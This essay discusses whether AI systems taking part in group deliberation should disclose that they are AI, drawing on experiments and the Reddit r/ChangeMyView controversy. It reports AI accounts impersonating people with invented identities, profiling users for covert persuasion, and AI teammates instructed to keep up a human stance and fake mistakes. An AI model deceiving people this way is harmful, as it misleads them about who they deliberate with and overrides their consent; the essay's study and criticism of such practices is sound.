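# Should an AI That Takes Part in Group Deliberation Say That It Is an AI?

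## The roles an AI can play in a deliberating group, and how much it can disclose

In 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich ran ten-minute online discussions about whether healthcare should use AI. In one discussion, a member with the screen name Terry objected that the technology is unreliable and would eliminate jobs. "Alex" then asked whether the group had considered how hard it is to fit AI into an existing healthcare system, a point nobody had made. Alex was a program, but Terry's group saw only its first name. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) describes how the researchers set the program to compare the conversation with a prepared list of arguments after two, five and eight minutes, and to post one that was missing.

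AI systems now speak in group discussions, guide small groups, draft the statements on which groups agree, and help individual members put their case. Whether such a system should say that it is an AI, and what else the people behind it should reveal, depends partly on how a notice affects people's behaviour, which experiments can measure. It also depends on what organisers owe participants, which is an ethical question, and on what the law requires. These considerations can support different answers. If an experiment showed that people behave the same way with and without a notice, that would remove a practical objection to giving one, but anyone who thinks participants have a right to know whom they are talking to would want the notice whatever the experiment showed.

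### Deliberation and where it takes place

Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons before forming a judgement or making a decision together. *Deliberation and Development* (2015) gives a looser, minimal definition, communication in which people weigh and reflect on their preferences, values and interests in matters of common concern, and lists it with voting and bargaining as one of three ways a democratic society makes decisions. Voting counts preferences as they stand and bargaining trades them off, while deliberation allows them to change. Guidance from the Scottish Government (2024) includes giving and taking public reasons and re-examining one's preferences among the hallmarks of deliberation. An AI can supply reasons, but it is much more doubtful that it has preferences to re-examine or any stake in the outcome, which is one reason people might care whether a participant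 is an AI.

The most formal setting is the citizens' assembly, where organisers choose members by lot so that the group roughly resembles the public. The OECD's *Innovative public participation* counts 733 assemblies and similar processes in 34 countries between 1979 and 2023. In Germany alone, organisers launched or completed 58 in 2025, according to *2025 review* (2026). One American assembly met in Snohomish County, Washington, in 2026 to decide how local government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* counts 40 residents, while Sanford (2026), in *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy*, counts 29. They met over three weekends and approved 35 recommendations. An AI could not join such an in-person assembly as a member unnoticed, but it could still write the summaries.

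In online forums, by contrast, people write under screen names, often over days, and usually nobody vouches for who they are. Public consultations, in which a government publishes a proposal and invites replies, are deliberative only in a loose sense, since the people who reply may never answer one another. They matter here because both citizens and officials can use AI in them. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* sorts 50 real cases from 22 countries into nine types of use. Some help citizens draft a contribution, some help officials group and analyse the contributions, and some help moderators keep out AI-generated submissions meant to distort the result.

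Consensus tools are software that turns members' separate opinions into statements the group may endorse. *Habermolt* (2026) mentions the Habermas Machine, which writes such statements, and Pol.is, a platform that uses members' votes on short statements to map where they agree and disagree.

### Four roles, and the false beliefs that go with them

An AI participant speaks as one member of the group, so if nobody discloses that it is an AI, the others will believe that one more person holds, or at least takes seriously, the view it puts forward. This matters a good deal in a small group. Most of the Zurich groups had five people, so Alex was a sixth voice. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, put one or two AI teammates into some of their groups of three. They report that 266 of the 905 people in the study were the only human in their group.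 Their two apparent colleagues were programs, each instructed to be either supportive or contrarian.

An AI facilitator guides the discussion by prompting quiet members, summarising, or raising points the group has missed. Members who mistake it for a human believe that a person is watching over the conversation, probably someone with training and a duty to be fair. They may then follow a prompt without examining it as they would an opponent's argument. The same software can serve as a participant or a facilitator with almost no change. Vuk and colleagues gave their program four name tags, "Alex", "Alex (Moderator)", "Alex (AI Participant)" and "Alex (AI Moderator)", without changing how it chose arguments. The role a group thinks an AI has is therefore separate from whether the group knows it is an AI.

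When an AI writes the group's statement, members who don't know this will assume that one of them, or a human chair, read all the opinions and chose the words. A human facilitator may instead edit a draft from the software, an arrangement that *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) distinguishes from a system that mediates alone. If the facilitator presents the edited draft as her own work, the group will overestimate how closely she has read what they wrote, though she is not exactly lying.

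An AI can privately help one member of the group, for instance by explaining the topic before the group meets or by wording a contribution. The other members will assume that the reasons and phrasing are that member's own, and expect the member to be able to defend them. How wrong they are depends on the kind of help. Translating a comment hardly misleads anyone about who holds the view, but supplying an argument that the member could not have made and does not quite follow does mislead them.

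Private aid can also produce the reverse mistake, in which people take a human's opinion for a machine's. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, formed 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". In one version of the experiment, the junior could privately send a dissenting view to the AI, which paraphrased it and posted it as its own. The AI also generated other counterarguments so that the seniors could not assume that any dissent came from the junior. Labeling that AI would correctly identify the sender, but the seniors still would not know that someone in their group disagreed with them. The protection did not work as its designers had hoped, because juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. With 24 groups, this is early evidence, but it counts against assuming that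 people feel secure when an AI speaks for them.

*Can You Say This for Me?* (2026) presents SecondVoice, a similar system for in-person meetings, which is instructed to preserve a participant's intended meaning and never reveal who the participant is. *Habermolt* goes further, with AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. Anyone who mistook a representative for the person it represents would think they were changing that person's mind when the person was not present.

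Lee and colleagues sort AI systems by whether they moderate, facilitate, mediate or debate in a discussion. Sorting them by what people would mistake them for is more useful for questions of disclosure.

### Degrees of disclosure

Disclosure comes in degrees. From least to most open they are:

1. Impersonation. The AI passes for a human by active pretence, such as an invented name, life story or profession. An account that begins "as a nurse of twenty years", when no such nurse exists, is an example.
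2. Silence. Nobody pretends anything and nobody mentions an AI, so people draw their own conclusions. Yan and colleagues told participants about the AI teammates only after the experiment was over.
3. Process-level disclosure. Organisers tell the group that some contributions may come from an AI, without marking which.
4. Identity disclosure. People learn that a given speaker or text is an AI's. The notice itself is a label, and "(AI Participant)" after a name is about as short as a label can be.
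5. Identity disclosure plus purpose disclosure. People also learn what the operator has instructed the AI to achieve, and for whom.

Impersonation and silence are both forms of concealment when they let people take an AI for a human. Silence does not always do this. Someone who opens the help window on a government website may well expect a chatbot, but someone who joins a discussion among citizens expects the others to be citizens. The line between impersonation and silence is also less sharp than the list suggests. In the study by Yan and colleagues, the AI teammates had the display names Kevin, Stuart or Bob, and giving an AI a human name is a standard part of impersonation. But the human participants got their names from the same short list, so nobody could tell from a name whether a teammate was human, which is closer to silence. Process-level disclosure, meanwhile, casts some doubt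 on everybody, and the others may take a member with an unusually polished style for the machine.

Labeling a participant as an AI discloses only one of three facts that its operator could hide: that it is an AI, who runs it, and what its instructions tell it to achieve. The operator can disclose any one of these without the other two. The tag "Alex (AI Participant)" disclosed that Alex was an AI, but not that a university ran it or that its instructions were to look for gaps in the argument. A message signed by a city planning office tells readers whom to hold responsible, but not that software wrote it or whether it is meant to inform or persuade them. An account whose profile reads "here to raise points nobody has mentioned" discloses its purpose, but not that it is an AI or who runs it.

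Real rules tend to require a mix of these facts. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) cites the European Union's regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisements to name their sponsor and be marked as advertisements. People therefore learn who is behind a message and part of its purpose, but not whether an AI wrote it. In their own experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed some participants a card with an AI label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide that it was trying to persuade. The organisation behind the chatbot was identified only as "a campaign promoting this policy".

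The most important fact to disclose probably depends on the AI's role. If it is a participant, the fact that it is an AI changes how much its support for a view should count. If it is the facilitator, members who learn that it is an AI still do not know whether its operator told it to bring them to agreement or to keep their disagreements open.

### Terms for reading the experiments

Most of the evidence comes from experiments with random assignment, in which chance decides who sees a label. With enough participants, the people who see it and the people who don't should be alike on average in everything else, so a later difference between them probably comes from the label. Random assignment differs from choosing an assembly's members by lot, which makes the assembly resemble the public. Volunteers from a paid survey site can be randomly assigned even if they don't resemble the public. In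 group experiments, researchers usually assign whole groups, because members influence one another and their answers are not independent. The second study by Vuk and colleagues had 2,611 people, or a little over 500 groups of five, spread over five versions of the discussion. The number of groups limits what such a study can detect.

The standard deviation (SD) describes how far values typically fall from their average. In the second study, the Zurich groups that talked without Alex raised an average of 15.4 different arguments, with an SD of 3.0, so a group that raised 18 was not unusual. An effect of 0.2 SD on that measure would be 0.6 of an argument per group. Expressing effects in SDs lets readers compare studies that used different scales.

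A confidence interval shows how uncertain an estimate from a sample is. A 95% interval gives the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data, provided the assumptions behind the analysis hold. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that over many valid uses, 95% of such intervals contain the true value, which is different from a 95% probability that one particular interval contains it. People very often confuse the two, and *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found errors of this kind even among people with advanced statistical training.

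Researchers normally call a difference "significant" if its p value is below 0.05. The p value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect and every other assumption were correct. A p value above 0.05 therefore means that the data do not clearly show a difference, though there may still be one. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, give the example of a comparison of heart rates in two small groups, with p = 0.28. If a gap of up to three beats per minute is too small to matter, there are too few data to rule out a larger one, so the result does not show that the heart rates were the same.

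An equivalence test can support the stronger claim that a label has no effect large enough to matter. Researchers first decide how large an effect would have to be to matter, then test whether the data rule out effects of that size in both directions. They check whether the 90% confidence interval lies wholly inside the limits (90% because each direction gets its own test at the 5% level). Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did this for a persuasive chatbot with and without an AI label, using limits of 3.7 points either way on a 100-point attitude scale, about 0.15 SD. The estimated difference was 0.06 points, with an interval from −1.97 to 2.08, so they could conclude that any effect of the label on persuasion in their setting was smaller than 3.7 points. A reader who thinks that two points matter in a close vote can still object to the limits. For the Zurich discussions, Vuk and colleagues report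 only that Alex's effect on the number of arguments did not differ significantly with and without an AI label, with p values of about 0.57. This result is compatible with the label having no effect or a modest one.

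## Anonymity and the case for leaving an AI unlabelled

When Alex asked Terry's group how AI would fit into an existing healthcare system, the question was worth as much as it would have been from a nurse. The best case for leaving an AI unlabelled starts from that thought:

1. A group should judge a contribution on its content.
2. People give the same content less weight when they know a machine produced it.
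3. A label therefore makes the group judge worse.
4. Deliberation already accepts anonymity for this reason, so an unlabelled AI is nothing new.

Leaving an AI unlabelled is meant to help a group judge its contributions on content. This matters because if a group ignores a sound warning because software raised it, the people who live with the decision suffer. But the argument justifies, at most, an AI not mentioning that it is an AI. An AI that invents a nursing career for itself gives the group false information, which can't help anyone judge on content.

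### What anonymity is for

The clearest precedent is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the early 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, the organisers send back a summary of the answers, and the experts answer again. The organisers do not attribute opinions to particular people (Dalkey, 1968, *Experiments in Group Prediction*), in order to avoid the problems that arise when experts meet. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports that whoever talks most sways the group, although talking a lot has very little to do with knowing a lot. It adds that much of the conversation serves the members' own interests and that people conform.

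In 1968, RAND tested the method on students in 14 groups of 11 to 30. They gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac-style questions, whose correct answers the experimenters knew. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made a group's estimates less accurate, while anonymous feedback made them more accurate. Dalkey warned against applying the results directly to other group tasks, such as formulating policy, which is the purpose of most deliberating groups. Sackman (1974), also at RAND, argued in *Delphi Assessment* that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

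Anonymity also limits what panellists can learn about one another. Khodyakov (2023), who directs RAND's online version of the method, writes that they often want this information to put the answers in context. A modified version from the 1990s drops anonymity and has the panel discuss its first ratings, usually in person, before rating again.

Other precedents for anonymity serve different purposes. In blind peer review, a journal hides the author's name so that reviewers don't favour a weak paper because it comes from a famous university. Reviewers who are also anonymous can safely criticise a powerful colleague. Orchestras audition musicians behind a screen, mainly to reduce discrimination against women. Forums that allow pseudonyms let people write about an illness or an employer without facing consequences at home or at work, and people who keep a screen name for years build a reputation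 under it.

In all of these cases, people know that something is hidden. The juror can see the screen, and the Delphi panellist knows that the answers come without names. Often somebody who knows the names, such as the journal's editor or the organisers who picked the panel, also vouches for the process. A group with an unlabelled AI doesn't know that anything is hidden. The precedents therefore support an announced rule that nobody will learn who said what, but give much weaker support to saying nothing.

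### The 2019 experiment on transparency and efficiency

The idea that machines perform worse when they are open about being machines comes in large part from one experiment. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues ran it between December 2017 and January 2018, almost five years before the release of ChatGPT, and reported it in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019). They recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with one partner. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

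About half the participants played with a person and half with a learning program called S++. The researchers told some of them the truth about their partner and told the rest the opposite:

| What the partner was | Told "human" | Told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 170 people | 180 people |
| Bot | 160 people | 188 people |

This design separates what the bot did from what people believed it to be. Overall, participants cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% of the time with humans. But the researchers estimated that believing a partner was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, whether or not the partner was one. People cooperated more with bots that passed as human than with real humans, but less with bots they knew to be bots. That second gap closed only late in the game, because cooperation between humans kept falling. The researchers also told another 190 people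 that their partner was a bot and that players do better if they treat it like a human, but this made essentially no difference.

Part of the ten-point penalty may come from how S++ reacts to uncooperative partners, rather than from a fixed human response to bots. The partner's supposed identity made no significant difference in the first round; the gap appeared from the second round on. S++ lowers its expected payoff when a partner's play earns it less than that, and then becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation. Its expected payoff fell furthest when people knew it was a bot. A program that adjusted more slowly might have lost less.

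A larger difficulty in applying the result to deliberation is that deliberation has no comparable measure of success. In the game, cooperation is a fair measure, since people who cooperated more also tended to earn more. But a group that accepts more of an AI's suggestions may have deliberated no better, or even worse.

Newer experiments have also superseded it. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played the same kind of game with either another person or GPT-5.2, a language model, and were told which. Without any conversation, people cooperated with the AI 49% of the time. One chat beforehand raised that to 84%. When they could chat before every round, they cooperated about eight percentage points more with the AI than others did with a human, although that gap was no longer statistically clear in the last three games. Nobody in this study talked to the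 AI while believing it was human, so a hidden AI might have done better still. But an openly labelled AI can win as much cooperation as a person, at least when it can talk and usually keeps its agreements.

In groups, the effects of disclosure vary with the setting. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, found that labelling one of four players as an AI had no effect large enough to matter on what the others paid into a common pot, in a game where players saw only the group's total. *A new sociology of humans and machines*, a 2024 review of the field, reports that a few undercover bots that always cooperate can raise cooperation among people, but that well-dispersed covert bots failed to do so in another study. In that study, a single bot that worked openly succeeded by suggesting that people connect with cooperators and drop defectors.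 Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, conclude that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation. Disclosure worsens results in some games, but there is no general trade-off between honesty and performance.

### From a discount to a worse judgement

People often rate content lower when it is labelled as AI-generated, though how much lower depends on what researchers ask them. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which disclosure reduced trust. However, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports nearly the same persuasive effect with and without a label.

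Even where a label does lead a group to discount a contribution, this makes the group's judgement worse only if the group would otherwise have given the contribution about the right weight. Suppose an argument deserves five points out of ten. If a group would give it five without a label and three with one, the label does harm. If the group would give it seven because it is fluently worded, a label that brings the score down to five does some good. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) gives reason to worry about the second case. It warns that when people have an AI add new material to a post, the post can look more credible although nobody has verified anything. Experiments that compare only the ratings of labelled and unlabelled content can't distinguish these cases, because they don't measure what the content deserved.

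When an AI is unlabelled, people still guess at the source. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which more than 11,000 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or an AI. The median respondent got 60% right, compared with 50% expected by chance. Holding the person and the picture fixed, people were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite, and this was as true of the AI's pictures as of the human ones. The data don't show whether people liked pictures because they thought them human-made or the reverse. Judging art is different from discussing politics, but if the same thing happens in a group whose members already suspect that an AI is present, they will tend to attribute the arguments they dislike to the AI, which is a worse basis for discounting an argument than an accurate label.

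### Argument and testimony

The principle that a group should judge on content works well for some contributions but hardly at all for others, such as first-hand testimony. If someone says "this policy raises costs because every clinic would need a second nurse at night", members can ask whether the clinics would need one, whether some already have one and what a nurse costs, all without knowing who raised the point. But the only support for "I was a patient there, and nobody came when I rang" is that the speaker was there. If the speaker is a program, there was no patient and the statement is worth nothing as evidence, so a listener who ignores it after seeing the label has corrected a mistake.

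A group can therefore check an argument without knowing who made it, but it has to judge testimony partly by who is giving it. The speaker's identity matters in a similar way when the group judges feelings and character. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports that labelling a message as AI-assisted made people treat it as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. This need not be prejudice, because a warm note normally takes some effort to write, and readers see that effort as a sign that the warmth is real. They lose that sign when software supplies the words.

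In practice, argument and testimony overlap. The argument about night nurses contains a factual claim that nobody will look up in a ten-minute discussion. Members will accept it from someone who sounds as if they work in a clinic. Whether a remark works as testimony depends on what listeners are relying on at that moment, and under time pressure they rely on the speaker more than they would like to admit. "I agree with Terry" is also testimony. The speaker adds no reason, but reports that one more person who will have to live with the decision agrees with Terry.

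An operator can limit an AI to offering arguments rather than personal experience. Vuk and colleagues compiled Alex's list of points from the answers of 66 experts in politics, academia and civil society. Alex introduced each point with "Have you considered", followed by a short explanation, and it claimed no experience and took no side. That may be one reason the AI label did not significantly affect the number of arguments in those discussions, although the study did not include a version of Alex that told personal stories.

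Anonymous testimony can still be useful if someone checks who may give it. The online Delphi panels that Khodyakov runs often include patients and caregivers, invited by the organisers for their experience. Readers of the discussion board don't know which patient wrote a comment, but they have reason to believe that a patient wrote it. An unlabelled AI on such a panel would remove the assurance that makes the anonymity acceptable.

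### Whether a machine is comparable to an anonymous person

A person who writes under a pseudonym still has a stake in the decision, because she will pay the tax or use the clinic under discussion. She may also change her mind, and she is only one participant. A program has no such stake, and its operator can run as many copies as he likes.

The number of separate participants matters even when nobody is trying to judge character. Delphi takes the median answer, the middle one, as the group's opinion, on the assumption that each answer comes from a different expert. If an operator secretly adds ten copies of a program to a panel of eleven people, and all the copies give the same figure, that figure will be the median of the 21 answers whenever at least one person answers lower and at least one higher. The people have almost no say, even though they outnumber the copies. One person with ten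 accounts could do the same, but most forums treat that as cheating and would be unlikely to accept pseudonymity as a defence.

In the older cases, anonymity also protects employees from their boss and women auditioning behind a screen from the jury's prejudice. An AI has no job to lose, and leaving it unlabelled mostly protects the operator from questions. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues use the orchestra's screen as a precedent for hidden bots, but concede that discrimination against machines is not a serious problem. Blind hiring serves both fairness and efficiency, whereas the efficiency gained by hiding a bot may conflict with respect and dignity.

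The comparison is much better when the AI speaks for a particular person. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had groups of three divide points worth money. All the players were human, but some were shown to the others as AI, and in mixed groups these players earned about 18% less per round. The gap was about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting on behalf of a human. If this carries over to deliberation, the label would disadvantage a resident who sends an AI to speak for her. This is the best argument against labels, although people dividing money have more reason to be hard on a machine than people exchanging reasons.

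This does not mean that the AI should pass as human, because in the experiment by Lee and colleagues the junior member's name would have stayed hidden even if the AI had been labelled. Anonymity also has a drawback. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) argues that full anonymity can take away minority members' sense that a contribution is really theirs.

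### Telling the group that some speakers may be AI

Process-level disclosure comes closest to what Delphi and blind review actually do, because members know that the organisers are keeping something from them.

The drawback of a general notice is that it makes people suspicious of everybody. In three experiments reported in *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) found that people trusted Airbnb hosts less if they believed that an AI had written the hosts' profiles, but only when they thought they were looking at a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles. A general notice tells a group that it is reading a similar mixture. The suspicion then falls partly on the wrong people, since, as *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) notes, most people cannot reliably tell the two kinds of text apart and go by false clues such as wordiness. In interviews for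 *PeerPen* (2026), about an AI writing aid for people who support one another online through mental illness, participants feared that the aid's mere availability would make readers doubt every comment, including those written without it.

By contrast, *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found that when the source of a message is uncertain, readers tend not to think about AI and still form a favourable impression. Both findings can be true, because the hosts' readers were already thinking about AI and ordinary readers often aren't. A notice that an AI is taking part protects people only if they remember it, but remembering it may cause the doubt that participants in *PeerPen* feared.

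Doubt about which speaker is the AI does the least harm to arguments, which members can assess whoever made them. It does the most harm to a real patient, whose story members may suspect a program wrote. Organisers could reduce this harm by announcing, for example, that one of the six speakers is an AI and that it will raise arguments but never claim an experience or a vote. Members could then believe the patient and still judge the arguments without knowing which came from the AI. This is an untested proposal, and it depends on the operator keeping the AI within those limits.

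*Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes that, at a minimum, an AI should always give a plain answer when someone asks whether it is one. This rule could accompany a general notice. In a private chat, it lets the user choose whether to find out, but in a group, everyone hears the answer when one member asks aloud, and a member who suspects nothing will never ask.

### Telling people afterwards, or asking them beforehand

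Researchers who hide an AI from participants usually disclose it at the end of the study. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), participants worked in groups, rated their teammates and guessed which were human, and only then learned that the study used AI teammates. Delaying disclosure is easier to defend in an experiment, where no public decision depends on the conversation, than in an assembly whose recommendations go to a council.

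For a real decision, it matters a lot whether disclosure comes before or after the vote. If it comes before, members have heard each argument without the label and can still reconsider anything they took on trust, whereas after the vote they can no longer use what they learn. They may still discount the AI's arguments once they know the source. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which people lowered their rating of an image when they learned, after rating it blind, that an AI had made it. But a member who sees her own opinion of an argument fall at that point can ask herself why, which is harder for someone who saw the label first. Delayed disclosure still works poorly for testimony, because people who have been moved by a patient's story may not be able to set its influence aside, and they may resent the attempt to move them.

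Consent in advance would answer part of the complaint about deception. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues pointed out that an AI cannot ask for consent during the interaction, because asking permission to pass as human would reveal that it is an AI. They concluded that people would have to agree on a general policy allowing machines to deceive them in some circumstances. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, responding to the study in Nature Middle East (2019), preferred a right to know that one is dealing with an AI in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

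A general policy is a weak kind of consent, because most of the people it covers will never have heard of it. A closed group can get stronger consent by asking each member directly. At the first session of an assembly, the organisers could ask all forty members whether they accept that some contributions will come from an AI, and that they will learn which ones before the final vote. Asking this is itself a process-level disclosure, so it raises the same suspicion. Members must also be able to refuse. If three do, the organisers can run the assembly without the hidden AI, or they can let the three leave and continue without them. The remaining group would no longer resemble the public, because everyone in it is comfortable with not knowing which contributions come from an AI.

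## Deception and consent when an AI passes as a person

Whether organisers must ask members before placing an unlabelled AI among them depends on whether its silence about being an AI deceives them. If it doesn't, they have much less to consent to. A member who finds out afterwards will probably feel that somebody lied to her, but the operator may truthfully reply that nobody said Alex, the AI, was human.

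### Lying, misleading and leaving a belief uncorrected

On a standard definition in philosophy, someone lies if they assert what they believe to be false in order to make another person believe it. Someone misleads if they cause a false belief without asserting it, by choosing true statements or other signals that suggest it. In a milder case, the other person already holds the false belief and the speaker knowingly doesn't correct it.

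Suppose a town is discussing whether to close a clinic at night, and one of the accounts belongs to an AI. If it posts "I nursed there for ten years", that is a lie. If it posts "anyone who has worked nights knows how thin the staffing gets", the sentence may be true, but it misleads readers, who will infer that the writer has worked nights. If it posts "has anybody asked what a second nurse would cost?", readers go on believing that a person is asking. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* describes this belief as a tacit presumption, because people assume a fluent partner is human unless something makes them suspicious.

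A program may be unable to lie because it has no beliefs or intentions. Its operator can still use it to lie, because they write its instructions and can foresee what readers will conclude.

Leaving someone's false belief uncorrected is wrong when they rely on it and can fairly expect you to correct it. A tourist mistaken for a local doesn't have to say so, but a man selling a car should speak up if he notices that the buyer wrongly thinks the brakes are new. A discussion among citizens is closer to the car sale, because members rely on one another when they decide what to believe. An AI that merely stays silent about what it is commits the mildest form of deception, but its operator still wrongs members who rely on its being a person.

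Silence is also hard to keep up. Alex managed it for ten minutes by only asking whether the group had considered something. In a longer conversation, somebody will ask Alex whether it lives nearby, and the operator will have to choose between an honest answer and a lie. *Socially fluent AI* made that choice in advance by instructing its AI teammates to keep up a human stance if anyone asked. It also told them to make occasional mistakes and correct themselves, which goes beyond silence because it is meant to keep people believing that the AIs are human. The study told everyone that they would work with other participants, which was false for those it placed with two AIs and no human teammate.

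An operator can also define lying in whatever way suits him. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quotes instructions that researchers had prepared for AI accounts on the discussion site Reddit. These ruled out "lying about facts and real events" but allowed the AI to make up a persona and share details of that persona's past. This differs from fiction, because people on Reddit thought they were reading about somebody's life. A novelist who writes "I was born in 1632" isn't lying, since his readers know that they are reading a novel.

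### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

Those instructions were part of an experiment that ran from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind, at least in part. The researchers wanted to know how persuasive AI is outside the laboratory. They told the moderators that they were from the University of Zurich but never published their names.

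Their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes the procedure. A program selected new posts that could be answered without knowledge of events after 2023, and each post was randomly assigned to one of three versions of the AI. For the personalised version, another program read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. For each post, the AI wrote 16 replies, a language model chose one through a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked it for harmful content. The reply appeared under one of the experiment's accounts after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

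| Version | What the AI worked from | Replies that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | The post and the guesses about its author | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned | The post, after training on past comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | (ordinary users' direct replies to posts) | 3% | 2–3% |

These rates come from 478 observations. The researchers had commented on 1,061 posts but left out those that later disappeared from the forum. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a rate of under 8%. The figures count different things, so the lower rate doesn't refute the higher ones, but it suggests that the result depends heavily on what is left out.

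The personalised version was the most intrusive, but it had no detectable advantage over the generic one. The users had neither given informed consent nor donated their data, but the instructions for the profiling program stated that they had done both, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The forum's moderators told users about the experiment in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). Their examples of the invented identities were a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, later analysed a public archive of 1,532 of the comments, from 33 accounts. They used a language model to label each comment, and checked 100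 of its identity labels themselves without finding systematic errors. About 43% of the comments claimed an identity in the first person. Nearly two thirds appealed to personal experience, while only 4% cited formal credentials. The experiment therefore combined impersonation with comments that claimed no identity but did not disclose that an AI had written them.

The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended, admitted they had broken the rule, and argued that the importance of the topic justified it. The moderators replied that they would have refused permission. They complained to the university and, on 26 April 2025, told the forum's members about the experiment.

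The draft states that the university's ethics committee approved the study, but the university told 404 Media that the committee had only given non-binding advice. The committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The moderators say that the researchers had planned arguments based on values and switched to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. The university also told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began, so responsibility lay with the researchers.

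The university at first told the moderators that its ethics commission had given the principal investigator a formal warning, but that it considered the risks minimal and the insights too important to suppress. But Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts. The title of The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) comes from Amy Bruckman, who has studied online communities for more than two decades. The article also quotes one of the researchers as saying that they were receiving dozens of death threats. The researchers eventually apologised and decided not to publish.

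The researchers had argued that only people who were unaware of the AI would react to it as they would to a real manipulator. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's data, without experimenting on its users. Alpert and Adams (2025) explain in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* that OpenAI had recruited testers to evaluate posts. The researchers were right that this method leaves something out, because it can measure how convincing people find an argument but not how they treat a hidden AI in their own forum.

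Yet their design could not show what hiding the AI added, because all three versions hid it. To measure that, they would have had to post the same kinds of replies with an AI label to a random share of the posters. Concealment would have added nothing if the labelled replies had also earned deltas 17% of the time, and would have accounted for the whole advantage over humans if they had earned them 3% of the time. Vuk and colleagues, by contrast, ran their discussions with and without a label identifying Alex as an AI.

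The comparison with humans also doesn't isolate the effect of using AI. The people who replied chose which posts to answer, and few of them are likely to have had 16 drafts to choose from. Willison points out that the AI may also have succeeded because it was allowed to invent a life story, which would help a human debater who was willing to lie. The archive can't be used to check this, because it doesn't record which version of the AI wrote each comment.

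### Four arguments for disclosure

The case against hiding an AI combines several complaints, and a label would not answer all of them equally well.

The most familiar complaint is that deception wrongs people even if no harm follows, because it leads them to make decisions on a false basis that somebody else chose. The best objection is that the false belief often makes no difference. If groups should judge arguments on their merits, a member loses nothing by wrongly thinking that a person asked about the cost of a second nurse. This is a good defence of Alex, and perhaps of the Reddit comments that claimed no identity, but it doesn't work for the invented rape survivor, because readers could only take that story on trust.

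The objection also assumes that the operator may decide what is relevant. The Reddit researchers told the moderators that disclosure would have made their study unfeasible, so they evidently expected users to care whether they were talking to an AI. Users might overreact to a label, but an operator who withholds it for that reason is overruling their judgement about whom to listen to. That needs more justification than leaving out a detail nobody would care about.

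Consent is a separate issue from deception, because people can object to being part of something even when they believe nothing false about it. The Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst explains in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that taking part in a study is a service, so people must know about the risks even if they are low. A member of a discussion group also gives something, even outside research. She may be willing to describe her illness to neighbours who are describing theirs, but not to a program whose operator keeps the transcript.

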